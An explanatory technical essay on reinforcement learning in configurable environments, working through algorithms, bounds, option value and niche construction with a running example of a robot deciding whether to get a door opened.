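Although the best policy can change as θ changes, Silva, Farina and colleagues proved that holding the policy fixed gives an exact result wherever the current policy stays optimal for slightly different configurations. Silva and colleagues had presented it as an approximation. For the door, the only exception is where the robot switches routes and the slope jumps from 0 to about 6.6. Silva, Farina and colleagues also derived a method that lets the policy vary, but it requires solving for one unknown per state plus one per state-action pair, which makes 24 unknowns instead of four on the four-cell map.

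The algorithm can deal with flat regions only by restarting. This works well with one door, because about 70 per cent of random starts have it open far enough for the robot to use, and five starts would all miss only about once in 400 attempts. Restarts are less reliable when several doors help only in combination. If a shortcut runs through ten doors, and the gradient leads towards it only when each door starts at least 0.3 open, fewer than 3 per cent of random starts meet that condition. Fifty restarts then miss the shortcut about one time in four. With twenty doors, fifty restarts miss it 96 per cent of the time.

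### Doors left open for no reason

Silva and colleagues tested P-iteration on corridors of different lengths, using 50 restarts and averaging the results over 30 runs. In the ten-column corridor, the score was −3.86 with one adjustable door and slightly lower, at −3.90, with five.

An owner with five adjustable doors can always leave four of them shut, so the best score with five can't be lower than the best score with one. The drop therefore comes from the search. In fact, −3.86 is the best possible score for any number of doors. A single door beside the goal gives every cell its shortest possible route, with an average value of −3.81, and opening that door costs 0.05. The same reasoning gives the best possible scores for the longer corridors:

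| Columns | Adjustable doors | Unchanged | Best possible | Found | Shortfall | Cost of one open door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −5.61 | −3.86 | −3.90 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 10 | −7.54 | −5.85 | −5.92 | 0.07 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 25 | −9.00 | −8.12 | −8.23 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The nearly fixed cost of each door may explain the shortfall. If a door the robot doesn't need starts half open, neither its value nor its cost leads the algorithm to move it, so it stays half open at nearly full cost. If such doors explain the whole shortfall, the average run left about one unnecessary door open in the shortest corridor, three in the next and eleven in the longest.

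The owner can easily repair this kind of error after the search by shutting each door in turn and leaving it shut if the score doesn't fall. This check requires solving one more MDP per door. It doesn't help with the opposite error, in which the search never finds a useful combination of doors.

P-iteration did well on the mazes, which are square grids with one long winding path to the goal. In a 15-by-15 maze with 14 adjustable doors, it raised the score from −9.56 to −7.24. This is close to the score of about −7.23 from opening the seven doors on the goal's side, which gives every cell its shortest route. Running time grew roughly with the cube of the maze's size, because larger mazes have more doors as well as more cells.

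### Why the problem is hard even when changes are free

No quick search is likely to avoid every such failure, because the problem is NP-hard. A small example of the 3-SAT proof by Silva, Farina and colleagues shows where the difficulty lies. Take a puzzle with two clauses:

$$(x_1\ \text{or not}\ x_2\ \text{or}\ x_4)\quad\text{and}\quad(\text{not}\ x_1\ \text{or not}\ x_3\ \text{or}\ x_4)$$

Each clause becomes a chain of states, and the agent starts in one of the two chains at random. It then passes through three states, one for each alternative in the clause, and at each it may escape to the goal. If the alternative is *x*₁, the chance of escape is an adjustable probability ε₁. If it is "not *x*₁", the chance is 1 − ε₁. The agent fails only if it escapes at none of the three states, so the chances of failure in the two chains are

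$$(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2\,(1-\varepsilon_4)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_3\,(1-\varepsilon_4)$$

Failure has a negative reward and everything else has a reward of zero, so the best possible value is zero. A configuration achieves it only if both products are zero, which requires at least one certain escape in each chain. This corresponds to at least one true alternative in each clause. Setting ε₄ to 1 solves this puzzle. A method that could always determine quickly whether a value of zero was achievable would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

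The problem is hard because several transitions depend on the same probability. Setting ε₁ to 1 makes the first chain safe but removes one of the escapes from the second. If every transition had its own setting, the owner could improve each one without harming the others. Silva, Farina and colleagues point out that efficient methods exist for a related model in which each uncertain probability has an independent range, but that model can't represent a shared probability.

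A door is also a shared setting, since its position affects travel in both directions. But the two effects don't conflict, because a robot can ignore an open door. If opening doors were free and none of them swung out across a passage, the owner could open them all. The choice is more likely to be hard when a setting helps in one place and hurts in another, as the direction of a one-way corridor can. Costs can also make it hard, because the owner then has to choose among doors that may help only in combination.

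### Moving the policy and the world by degrees

The second main algorithm, Safe Policy-Model Iteration, improves the world and the policy in the same way. Metelli and colleagues start with a policy π and a set of transition probabilities *P*. At each round they select a target for each, π̄ and *P̄*, usually the ones that promise the largest immediate gain. They then move part of the way towards the targets:

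$$\pi'=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\bar\pi,\qquad P'=(1-\beta)\,P+\beta\,\bar P$$

Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the new policy follows the target policy one time in ten and the old policy otherwise. If the door is open in the target world and β is 0.1, the door opens a tenth of the remaining way.

They choose α and β to maximise the guaranteed improvement, using the lower bound introduced earlier:

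$$J(P',\pi')-J(P,\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha A_\pi+\beta A_P}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma\,\Delta Q}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

The first term is the advantage. *A*π is the average gain from following the target policy for one step and then going back to the old one. *A*P is the average gain from one step in the target world. Both averages cover the states that the agent visits now. Once the policy or the world changes, the agent will visit other states, where the gains may be smaller or may turn into losses. The second term is a penalty for that risk. ΔQ is the largest difference in value between any two pairs of state and action, and *D* measures how far the policy and world have moved:

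$$D=\alpha^2 d_\pi D_\pi+\alpha\beta\,(d_\pi D_P+D_\pi d_P)+\gamma\,\beta^2 d_P D_P$$

Here *D*π is the largest difference between the old policy and its target in any state, and *d*π is the average difference over the states the agent visits. *D*P and *d*P are the corresponding differences for the world. Halving a step halves its advantage but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so if either advantage is positive, a small enough step is certain to improve performance.

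Metelli and colleagues prove that the best step by this measure always either changes only the policy or only the world, or moves one of them all the way to its target and adjusts the other by the amount that maximises the bound. This is because the middle part of *D* adds a penalty for changing both at once, which gives the bound a saddle shape with no peak where both steps are partial. The algorithm therefore compares only four candidates in each round.

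If only one of the two moves, its guaranteed gain is proportional to

$$\frac{A_\pi^2}{d_\pi D_\pi}\ \text{ for the policy}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{A_P^2}{\gamma\,d_P D_P}\ \text{ for the world.}$$

When neither the environment nor the policy is close to its target, the agent can use this comparison to decide which to change next. Doubling an advantage quadruples the guarantee, while doubling the distance to the target by both measures cuts the guarantee to a quarter.

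Suppose the robot at the shut door picks "right" or "down" at A with equal probability. This policy has a value of −3.37. The target policy is always to go right, and the target world has the door fully open.

| Change | Best step | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, towards "right" | 1.8 per cent of the way | 0.011 |
| World, towards an open door | 2.3 per cent of the way | 0.032 |

The door should therefore move first. As it opens, going right becomes less of an advantage, and once the door is about 0.3 open, "down" becomes the better target for the policy. In the end, the door is open and the robot goes straight through it.

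If the robot had already settled on "right", opening the door would have no advantage and trying "down" would have a negative advantage, so the algorithm would stop at −2.71. An agent that still tries several actions can therefore discover the value of changes that a settled agent can't, but only if the useful action is among those it tries.

Requiring steady improvement can also trap the algorithm when there is no policy to choose. Metelli and colleagues construct a small example with one action in each state and a world that can be any mixture of two extremes. Each extreme carries a small risk of a heavy penalty, and mixing them raises that risk. If the penalty is 100 points, either extreme is worth about −4 and an even mixture about −12. An algorithm that starts at the worse extreme stays there, because moving toward the better one would lower performance at first.

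### A student and a racing car

Metelli and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, a student assigns numbers to letters, and an automatic teacher presents statements such as "A + C = 3". The student earns 1 point whenever the assignment agrees with the current statement. The student's policy space is limited because the total change in the numbers at each step can't exceed a fixed amount. The configuration is how the teacher chooses statements.

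The table shows how many rounds each method took to converge in three versions of the problem. Each version has three letters that can be 0 or 1, and statements that each involve two of the letters.

| Letters the student can change at each step | Safe Policy-Model Iteration | Alternating changes | Policy first, then world | World first, then policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15,410 | 22,707 | 31,122 | 14,257 |
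| Two | 3,313 | 8,434 | 3,313 | 22,846 |
| Three | 2,945 | 5,891 | 2,945 | 18,090 |

A student who can change two letters can satisfy any statement about two letters immediately, so changing the teacher adds nothing once the policy is good. That would explain why the combined method and the policy-first method took the same number of rounds in the last two rows. A student who can change only one letter sometimes can't satisfy the next statement, so a teacher who picks suitable statements helps. In that version, starting with the policy took about twice as long as the combined method, and starting with the world was slightly faster.

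In these versions, the combined method therefore avoided the worst results of committing to one order, though it was not always the fastest. In a problem with two letters that could take values from 0 to 3, it converged in 14,187 rounds, while alternating changes took 11,772 and the policy-first method had not converged after 50,000. These figures measure speed of convergence. On the quality of the result, Metelli and colleagues report that learning both the policy and the world gave a higher final return than learning either alone.

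The second experiment was a simulated race on a grid. The driver could change speed in one direction at a time and earned 1 point for reaching the finish within 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.9. The adjustable setting on the first track was the car's stability. The car responded to the driver more reliably at high speed at one extreme of this setting, and at low speed at the other. The model had 675 states.

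The combined method adjusted the car to maximum high-speed stability while the driver was still learning, then moved it back to a mixture of the two extremes. The policy-first method went directly to the mixture once the driver had finished learning. It reached a similar final return, so the early adjustment made little difference. Adjusting the car first was less effective, because changes to the car helped little while the driving was still poor.

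On another track, the team could also boost the engine, which allowed higher speeds but made a breakdown more likely. The combined method first went through a long period in which the driver could not reach the finish, then settled on high-speed stability with an intermediate boost. It converged sooner than the alternatives on this track.

In these experiments, it works better to improve a poor policy before adjusting the world, but for the undecided robot, the door should be opened first. These results are compatible because a driver who never reaches the finish gains nothing from a better car until the driving improves, whereas the robot already knows how to reach B and benefits from an open door as soon as it tries "down".

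The racing model describes each world as a mixture of a few extreme ones. Two settings with two extremes each give four worlds to specify, and Silva, Farina and colleagues note that this count grows exponentially with the number of settings. P-iteration needs only one number for each door. A mixture is still convenient when one setting affects many transitions, as an engine does. But it relies on a half-boosted engine behaving like the average of a boosted and an unboosted one, which a modeller would have to check.

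### When each adjustment has a cost

Safe Policy-Model Iteration leaves out modification costs. In the racing experiment, moving the car's configuration to one extreme and part of the way back added no cost. A simple correction would subtract the extra cost of each step from its guaranteed gain, which should work if the cost grows steadily with the size of the change.

Adjusting the world step by step fails if each adjustment carries a fixed penalty. The undecided robot's first step guarantees a gain of only 0.032 points, so it isn't worth taking if the user has to walk to the door for each adjustment, at a penalty of 0.25 points. Yet a single visit to open the door fully, followed by the right policy, would raise the robot's value from −3.37 to −1.

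The robot's owner can avoid this problem by working through all the steps on a computer and then changing the building once. The algorithm allows this because it assumes the possible worlds are known. But then no robot experiences the intermediate steps, so a guarantee that none of them makes things worse matters much less. Metelli and colleagues have industrial machinery in mind, where a bad policy might cause damage during learning. The guarantee is most useful there if operators can adjust the settings often and cheaply.

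### Continuous worlds and newer bounds

Both algorithms need a model of how each configuration behaves, and the experiments described here used a limited number of states. *Reinforcement Learning in Configurable Continuous Environments* (Metelli, Ghelfi and Restelli, 2019) addresses continuous environments. Metelli lists its method among the learning methods for a configurator and an agent that share one reward.

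Metelli's 2024 bounds also apply to continuous problems, and their smoothness requirement includes the condition

$$\gamma\,L_p\,(1+L_\pi)<1$$

*L*p limits how far apart two outcomes can be, relative to the distance between the states and actions that produced them. *L*π limits how far apart two of the policy's actions can be, relative to the distance between the states in which the agent takes them.

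The robot at the door doesn't meet this condition. It goes right at A and down at X1, which is one cell away. If the distance between "right" and "down" is *c*, then *L*π is at least *c*. *L*p is at least 1, because robots that stay still in adjacent cells remain one cell apart. *L*p is also at least 1/*c*, because "right" and "down" from A lead to cells at least one step apart. So *L*p(1 + *L*π) is at least 2, whatever *c* is. With γ at 0.9, the left side is at least 1.8, and the condition could hold only if γ were below 0.5.

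The newer bounds also have a weakness in how the penalty scales. When Metelli separates the effects of the policy and the world, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance moved, not to its square as before. The advantage also grows in proportion to the distance, so a smaller step doesn't generally turn a negative guarantee into a positive one. Metelli calls this result looser and offers the bounds as a starting point for future algorithms. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments.

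The 2018 algorithm leaves a gap in its treatment of costs. The budgets of Lu and colleagues and the running costs in *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* help fill it, but neither removes the underlying hardness.

### Changing the world only while the agent learns

Sometimes an agent has to perform in the original world, but its trainers can alter the world in which it practises. The rule J(θ) − C(θ) assigns no benefit to such a change, since the world goes back to θ₀ afterwards. The change still helps because the agent loses less while learning, or finds a good policy it would otherwise have missed.

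*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes environment shaping, in which trainers change either the agent's starting states or the transition probabilities, then test the agent in the unmodified world. In one of the five simulated tasks, an agent has to pick up an axe and catch deer, and is rewarded only for a catch. The ordinary deer run away, so the trainers added docile deer that walk towards the agent. This let the agent succeed by luck while its policy was still poor. As it caught the docile deer, only the ordinary ones remained, and the task became harder without further intervention.

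The agents in these experiments learned in one continuous run, without being reset to a starting position. Without help, they often got stuck in corners or in areas with no resources. The researchers compared environment shaping with no shaping and with reward shaping, in which the agent earns extra points for intermediate steps such as picking up an object. Agents trained with environment shaping did best on the original version of every task. Reward shaping can mislead an agent because the policy that earns the most extra points may not complete the task.

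The researchers also found that practice could become easier in a less predictable world. When they made the deer or other workers move at random more often, the agent encountered more situations even when it did nothing useful. The experiments were all run in simulation, and people designed the helpful changes for each task, so the results don't show how easily a trainer could find such changes for a physical robot.

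A robot learning to reach B shows which temporary changes are safe. If it practises with the door open, it will learn to go straight down, which fails once the door shuts. Its trainers could instead start it at X2, then at X1 and finally at A. A robot choosing among its five actions at random has a one in five chance of reaching B on its first move from X2, but only a one in 125 chance of completing the three-step route from A without a mistake. What it learns at X2 and X1 remains correct when it starts from A, because the trainers have changed only its starting point.

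## Changes that last, wear out or go wrong

Trainers who open the door only for practice decide when to shut it, but when a user opens it for a delivery, it may stay open for an hour or a month. The value of opening it then depends on how many trips the robot makes while it is open.

Suppose first that the door stays open for good, and that a point lost on a later trip counts as much as a point lost today. The robot then saves 1.71 points on every trip from A. If it loses 5 points by opening the door, it will have made up that loss after three trips, when its total savings reach 5.13 points, up from 3.42 after two.

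Now let *q* be the probability that somebody shuts the door before each later trip, and suppose that nobody reopens it. The door is certain to be open on the first trip, open on the second with probability 1 − *q*, and so on. The expected saving is

$$1.71\,\big[1+(1-q)+(1-q)^2+\dots\big]=\frac{1.71}{q}$$

If opening the door takes 5 points, it is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is below about 0.34. The same limit applies if the user will reopen the door whenever it shuts, because the trade-off is the same each time. With *q* at 0.2, the door needs reopening every five trips on average, and the robot is 0.71 points better off per trip.

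The formula assumes that the trips never end. With *q* at 0.2, a robot due for retirement should have the door opened only if it has at least four trips left. The formula also assumes that the robot knows when the door has shut. If it can't see the door from A, it will try "down" once after the door has shut and lose 0.73 points before going round, which lowers the limit on *q* to about 0.30.

Making a change last can be worth more than making the change. If *q* is 0.5, opening the door is worth 3.42 points, too little to justify a cost of 5. A wedge that reduced *q* to 0.1 would raise the value to 17.1 points, so the owner should buy the wedge and have the door opened if together they cost less than that.

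### A problem whose states are worlds

A formula is enough when there is one door and one kind of change, but an agent that can make several changes, some of which may fail, has to plan them in sequence. Lu and colleagues model this with two MDPs. The lower MDP is the ordinary task. Each state of the upper MDP is a possible set of transition probabilities for the lower one, and each action is an attempt to change those probabilities.

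In the river example, the lower-level states are the robot's positions in the water and the lower-level actions are its movements. The upper-level state is the arrangement of stepping stones. A stone may wash away, so the upper level has its own transition probabilities. The robot can alter the river only at the start of each episode.

Let Q(θ′ | θ, *b*) be the probability that change *b* turns configuration θ into θ′, and let C(θ, *b*) be the cost of attempting it. The upper-level reward is

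$$R(\theta,b)=\sum_{\theta'}Q(\theta'\mid\theta,b)\,J(\theta')-C(\theta,b)$$

This is the earlier rule, J(θ) − C(θ), averaged over the attempt's possible outcomes. The agent chooses changes to maximise the sum of these rewards over all episodes, with a second discount factor, λ, between episodes.

Bi-level value iteration, their method for solving the model, begins with the lower level. For each configuration, it repeatedly updates the value of every state until it has the best policy and J(θ). It then does the same at the upper level, where W(θ) is the value of starting from configuration θ:

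$$W(\theta)\leftarrow\max_b\Big\{-C(\theta,b)+\sum_{\theta'}Q(\theta'\mid\theta,b)\,\big[J(\theta')+\lambda W(\theta')\big]\Big\}$$

The upper level has to look ahead, as an example with invented numbers for the river shows. Suppose a crossing is worth 2 points in the bare river and 8 with a stone in place. Laying a stone deducts 4 points, and the stone holds with probability 0.6. A stone that has held for one crossing is still there for the next with probability 0.5, and λ is 0.9. For a single crossing, laying a stone scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 − 4 = 1.6, which is less than the 2 points for leaving the river bare. But over all the crossings it may last, a stone that holds adds 6/(1 − 0.45), or 10.9 points. With a 0.6 chance of holding, an attempt adds 6.5 points on average, which is more than the 4-point deduction. In the calculation, "leave it" is the better choice in the first round of updates,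 and "lay a stone" is better from the second round on.

Lu and colleagues print the update without the −C(θ, *b*) term shown above. Their definition of the reward subtracts the cost, but their algorithm adds up only the J values. Followed literally, the algorithm would have the robot lay a stone whenever the river was bare, even if each attempt cost 7 points and was worth 6.5. *Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2026), a set of conference slides on the same model, prints the update in the same form. The omission may be only a slip in the write-up, since the experiments assign a cost to the changes.

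One of those experiments is small enough to check by hand. A trader buys and sells in a market with three modes, and an upper-level action (raising, lowering or keeping an interest rate) makes some modes more likely than others. The printed rewards don't specify what staying out of the market earns. If it earns nothing, the best trading policies in the three modes are worth about 8, 34 and 13. The upper-level actions cost at most 0.5, which is too little to change the best upper-level policy of raising the rate in every mode.

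Lu and colleagues report that, over 100 test episodes, their method earned more on average than changing the rate at random or drawing the mode at random, and came closest to an ideal in which the best mode never ended. The hand calculation suggests that it still fell well short of that ideal. In the long run, the best policy earns about 19 points per episode after costs, compared with 18 for a randomly drawn mode and 34 for the ideal. Better planning cannot close this gap, because raising the rate in the best mode keeps the market there only half the time.

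They also tested the model on two simulated control tasks. In one, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and could switch among four versions with different cart masses, pole masses and pole lengths. In the other, it crossed a grid and could adjust the probability of slipping sideways. The 2026 slides add a robot arm that has to reach a target, which the upper level can move at a penalty proportional to the square of the distance.

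### Spending a budget on many small changes

Lu and colleagues also consider a world that changes by itself between episodes, as a road does when nobody maintains it. Here the agent can alter any transition probability by any amount, the changes always succeed, and a budget limits their total cost. The cost of each alteration *x* grows exponentially:

$$C(x)=\beta\,\big(e^{\alpha|x|}-1\big)$$

Opening a door by a fraction θ changes two probabilities: "down" from A becomes more likely to lead to B and less likely to lead back to A. With α at 3 and β at 1, the penalty for opening one door fully is 38 points, while the penalty for opening ten doors by a tenth each is only 7. The formula therefore favours slight changes in many places. That suits a road with many small potholes, but the robot gets no benefit from a door that is less than about 0.3 open.

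Lu and colleagues make the problem easy to solve by replacing the value of a policy with a straight-line approximation around the present world. The approximation is accurate only for very small changes. A robot that keeps trying "down" at the shut door scores −10, and its score at first rises at a rate of 90 points per unit of opening. A straight line at that rate predicts a score of +80 for a fully open door, but the true score is −1. They suggest recalculating the line as the solution moves, which would correct such errors.

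The test had three states and two episodes with different transition probabilities. The optimised changes raised the average value of a state by 84 per cent. Random changes within the same budget sometimes left the agent worse off than no change.

In this version, each alteration lasts for one episode, and the next episode starts in whatever environment would have occurred without it. This suits repairs that never outlast an episode, but it would undervalue a lasting change such as a wedge.

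### How accurate a forecast has to be

All these calculations take J(θ′) as known, although the agent may never have acted in configuration θ′. Lu and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error. Let δ be the largest amount of probability that the agent's model puts in the wrong place, for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and *r*max, the value of any policy in the model differs from its true value by at most

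$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound requires non-negative rewards, but the robot's rewards are −1 and 0. This makes *r*max 0, so the bound would be 0 even for an inaccurate model. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all non-negative without affecting any comparison between policies. With γ at 0.9, the bound is then 90δ. If the present world is known exactly, the robot needs δ below 0.019 to be certain of a gain of 1.71 points from opening the door.

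If an action works nine times in ten, the robot needs about 1,000 tries to estimate its success rate to within 0.019, and it would have to do this for every action in every cell.

The bound is somewhat stricter than it needs to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a further δ of its probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track instead how much the real and predicted futures still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after *t* steps. When only the transition probabilities are uncertain and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible error is

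$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

At γ = 0.9, this allows a δ of up to 0.023 for the same gain. The improvement is small here but grows with the error. Once δ exceeds 0.11, the older bound is more than 10 points, the largest possible difference between two policies. Lobel and Parr also use a two-state world to show that no better bound is possible in general. In that world the agent stays for ever in a state that earns 1 point per step, but in the model it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state that earns nothing and has no exit.

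Failures at the door itself would do far less harm than that worst case. If "down" through the open door failed with probability 0.019, the robot would lose less than 0.02 points, because it could just try again. The move would have to fail seven times in ten to wipe out the whole gain. But something like the worst case could happen on the other side if the open door encourages people to walk through B and one of them takes the waiting robot to a storeroom, where it loses a point per step for ever. A 2.6 per cent chance of this at each step would wipe out the gain of 1.71 points.

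If nobody has tried a change, the agent has no observations to count, so a general bound can't certify anything. The agent needs other reasons to believe that the change won't affect most of the world. If the owner knows that opening the door affects only movement between A and B, a rough guess about how easily the robot gets through is enough. Without that knowledge, even a precise measurement at the door is little help in judging the risk in the next room.

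Lu and colleagues extend their bound to the upper level, adding the error from changes that don't produce exactly the intended configuration. The 2025 version multiplies this error by the largest probability of starting in any one state. For a robot equally likely to start in any of four cells, that would cut the error to a quarter. This can't be right, because an error of one point in every cell averages to one point. The 2026 slides remove the factor from the main terms but keep it in a term for uncertainty about whether changes succeed, where it can still make the bound too low.

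### Trying a change before paying for it

A trial may show whether a change will work when theory can't. Suppose a motorised door opener would cost 40 points and serve the robot for fifty trips. It will save 85.5 points in total if its sensor detects the robot, and nothing otherwise. The owner puts the chance that it works at 0.4. Buying it outright has an expected value of 34.2 − 40, or −5.8, so the owner should not buy it outright.

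A supplier now offers to lend the opener for one test run, which would cost the owner 5 points and show for certain whether the sensor works. The owner would buy the opener only if the test succeeded, and would then gain 45.5 points. The trial's expected value is 0.4 × 45.5 − 5, or 13.2 points, so it is well worth having even though buying the opener looked like a bad choice.

Let *p* be the chance that the change works, G its benefit if it does, and C its cost. If the owner would otherwise do nothing, a conclusive trial is worth *p*(G − C), because it may reveal a gain the owner would have passed up. If the owner would otherwise go ahead, the trial is worth (1 − *p*)C, the expected waste it prevents. For the door opener, a 5-point trial is worthwhile when *p* is between 0.11 and about 0.88. Outside that range, the owner is confident enough to decide without it.

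The owner should test the whole change for a short time, with a robot that has replanned its route. Opening the door only a quarter of the way would take little effort but would show no benefit.

Short trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If the robot waited at B for 20 steps, with a 0.026 probability at each step that somebody would take it away, the trial would end without incident about 59 per cent of the time. A successful trial would show that the robot can get through the door but would be only weak evidence that it is safe on the other side.

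### Changes that nobody can undo

The owner can return the opener after a disappointing trial. When a change is permanent, its timing also matters. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the economics of this problem for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the future is uncertain, the commitment can't be reversed, and the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime.

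Suppose the owner could remove the door and its frame for 10 points. The robot makes ten trips this year and ten next year, so the gap would save 17.1 points each year. But the owner thinks there is an even chance that the room behind the door will become a cold store next year, and will know by the end of this year. If it does, the escaping cold air would leave the owner 30 points worse off next year, after counting the robot's savings.

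| Decision | Stays an office | Becomes a cold store | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the door now | 24.2 | −22.9 | 0.65 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 7.1 | 0 | 3.55 |
| Never remove it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the door now has a positive expected value, so under the rule J(θ) − C(θ) the owner would remove it if the only alternative were never removing it. Waiting is better by 2.90 points. The owner loses this year's savings but avoids the bad outcome by removing the door only after learning that the room will stay an office.

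Economists use "option value" for two different quantities. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value relates to the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment. According to *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014), the quasi-option value is the value of learning if the decision-maker waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of waiting when learning is possible. An owner who waited but learned nothing would never remove the door and would score 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 3.55, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the advantage of waiting over acting now, is 2.90.

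Even a permanent change is sometimes worth making immediately. If the chance that the room stays an office is above about 0.57, the owner should remove the door now, because this year's savings outweigh the risk. Below 0.49, removing it now has a negative expected value. The option to wait changes the decision only between those two figures, where removing the door now has a positive expected value but waiting has a higher one. That range would be wider if this year's savings were smaller.

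The owner may also have an option between waiting and committing. If somebody could prop the door open for a year at a cost of 12 points, the robot would still save 17.1 points this year and the owner could decide about the frame later. That plan is worth 8.65 points on average, more than twice as much as waiting, although propping the door open costs more per year than removing it for good. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) similarly found that some standard conclusions need modifying when a decision-maker can choose how much to develop, rather than only all or nothing.

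A decision can be irreversible even if its physical effects can be undone. The OECD also treats money spent on equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets, as irreversible. The owner of a motor built for one particular door can switch it off at any time, but can't get back the 40 points spent on it.

Waiting helps when the missing information is about the circumstances in which a change will have to work. The owner will learn about the cold store, for example, whether or not the door is still there. But finding out about the change itself, such as whether a sensor detects the robot, takes a trial, and waiting only postpones the benefit.

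### Changes that later generations inherit

Some changes outlast the agent that made them. Niche construction can leave later generations an altered environment, which biologists call ecological inheritance. *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996) presents a mathematical model of this process with two genes. One gene affects how much organisms alter their environment, and the other affects a trait whose usefulness depends on the state of that environment.

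They found that niche construction can cause evolutionary inertia and momentum. A simplified example shows how a lag could do this. Suppose the amount of some resource depends on the average share of builders over the last five generations, and a trait is useful only when that average exceeds one half. If every organism suddenly starts building, the average is 0.2 in the first generation and 0.4 in the second, so selection still works against the trait until the third. If they all stop much later, the trait remains useful for two more generations.

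In the model, a gene variant that would otherwise be harmful could also spread to the whole population. Niche construction could maintain a stable mixture of variants where biologists would expect only one to survive, or eliminate a mixture that would otherwise be stable. Laland and colleagues suggest that evolution may proceed in cycles: organisms change their surroundings, and the altered surroundings then select among the organisms.

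Their first model left out the fact that environments also change by themselves, as in the example of the robot's door. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999) added independent renewal and depletion of the resource in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*. Other researchers later modelled what the builders themselves gain. *Evolutionary models of niche construction*, an annotated list, describes a 2008 model by Kylafis and Loreau in which niche construction lets plants persist on infertile soil where they would otherwise die out.

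Biologists disagree about how much these results should change evolutionary theory. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), written jointly by a prominent advocate and a group of sceptics, describes the advocates' view that niche construction is an evolutionary process as important as natural selection. A reader can accept the models without accepting that claim. The models also don't show that inherited changes are good for those who inherit them. Natural selection favours traits that help their bearers reproduce now, even if those traits harm a later generation.

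The result about harmful variants has a practical counterpart for designed agents. Suppose the door between A and B has been open for years, and the owner replaces the original robot with a cheaper model that can only go straight down. The new robot would have been useless in the original building, but with the door open it does as well as the old one. If somebody now has to shut the door, the new robot loses 9 points per trip, whereas the old one would have lost 1.71 by going round. The door is no harder to shut than before, but replacing the robot has made the loss from shutting it about five times as large.

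## The cost of asking for help

A robot without arms can't open the door between A and B, so it gains from the shorter route only if somebody else opens the door. Earlier calculations treated the cost of getting the door opened as a single number, such as 5 points. Much of that is enlistment cost, which covers everything required to get help. Different people bear different parts of it.

| Part | At the door | Who bears it |
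|---|---|---|
| Finding a helper | Travelling to an office where somebody is in | The robot |
| Explaining | Saying which door to open | Both |
| Waiting | Standing at A until the user arrives | The robot, and whoever wants the package |
| Refusal | Time lost on a request that brings no help | Mostly the robot |
| Mistakes | The user opens the wrong door | The robot, and the user if it asks again |
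| Checking | Looking at the door, or trying it | The robot |
| Interruption | Leaving a desk and losing a train of thought | The helper |

The robot's reward counts only its own steps, so the helper's effort affects the decision only if the modeller includes it in the modification cost, C(θ). If the modeller leaves it out, the robot might call somebody out of a meeting to save itself one step. The helper may also benefit. In the door example, the user is waiting for the package, so a quicker delivery partly makes up for the interruption.

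The arithmetic is simplest when the helper is cooperative, wants no payment and has no reason to prefer the door shut.

### Break-even odds at the door

Suppose the user is certain to come but takes a while to arrive. The robot loses a point on each step it waits and another when it goes through the door. With γ = 0.9, waiting one step gives a score of −1.9, which is 0.81 better than going round. Waiting two steps gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, the same as going round. These two scores are equal at any discount factor, because the robot loses a point on each of three steps either way.

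Usually the robot can't be certain of getting help. Let asking take one step, and let *p* be the probability that the door is open at the end of it. If the door is still shut, the robot goes round. Its expected score is

$$-1+0.9\,\big[\,p(-1)+(1-p)(-2.71)\big]=-3.439+1.539\,p$$

This is better than −2.71 when *p* is above 0.729/1.539, or about 0.47. A successful request saves the third step of the trip, while a failed one adds a fourth. Asking is therefore worthwhile when *p*γ² is greater than (1 − *p*)γ³, which gives

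$$p>\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

The limit is always below one half, since discounting makes the fourth step count for less than the third.

If the robot loses 0.5 points for interrupting the user, whatever the answer, the score for asking becomes −3.939 + 1.539*p*. Asking is then worthwhile only if *p*, the probability that the user agrees, is above 1.229/1.539, or about 0.80. If the deduction applies only when the user gets up and opens the door, the threshold is about 0.70. If the deduction is more than 0.81 points, the robot should never ask, even if the user always agrees.

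The robot can improve these odds by asking earlier. If it messages the user while charging and gets a reply before it sets out, a refusal doesn't delay it. If the interruption counts as a loss of 0.5 points, *p* then only has to exceed 0.5/1.71, or about 0.29.

*p* is easy to overestimate because the user has to be there, agree to help and open the right door. If the chances of these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, *p* is about 0.65. That would justify a request if interruptions carried no penalty, but not if the robot deducts 0.5 points for each one, even if it deducts nothing on days when the user is out.

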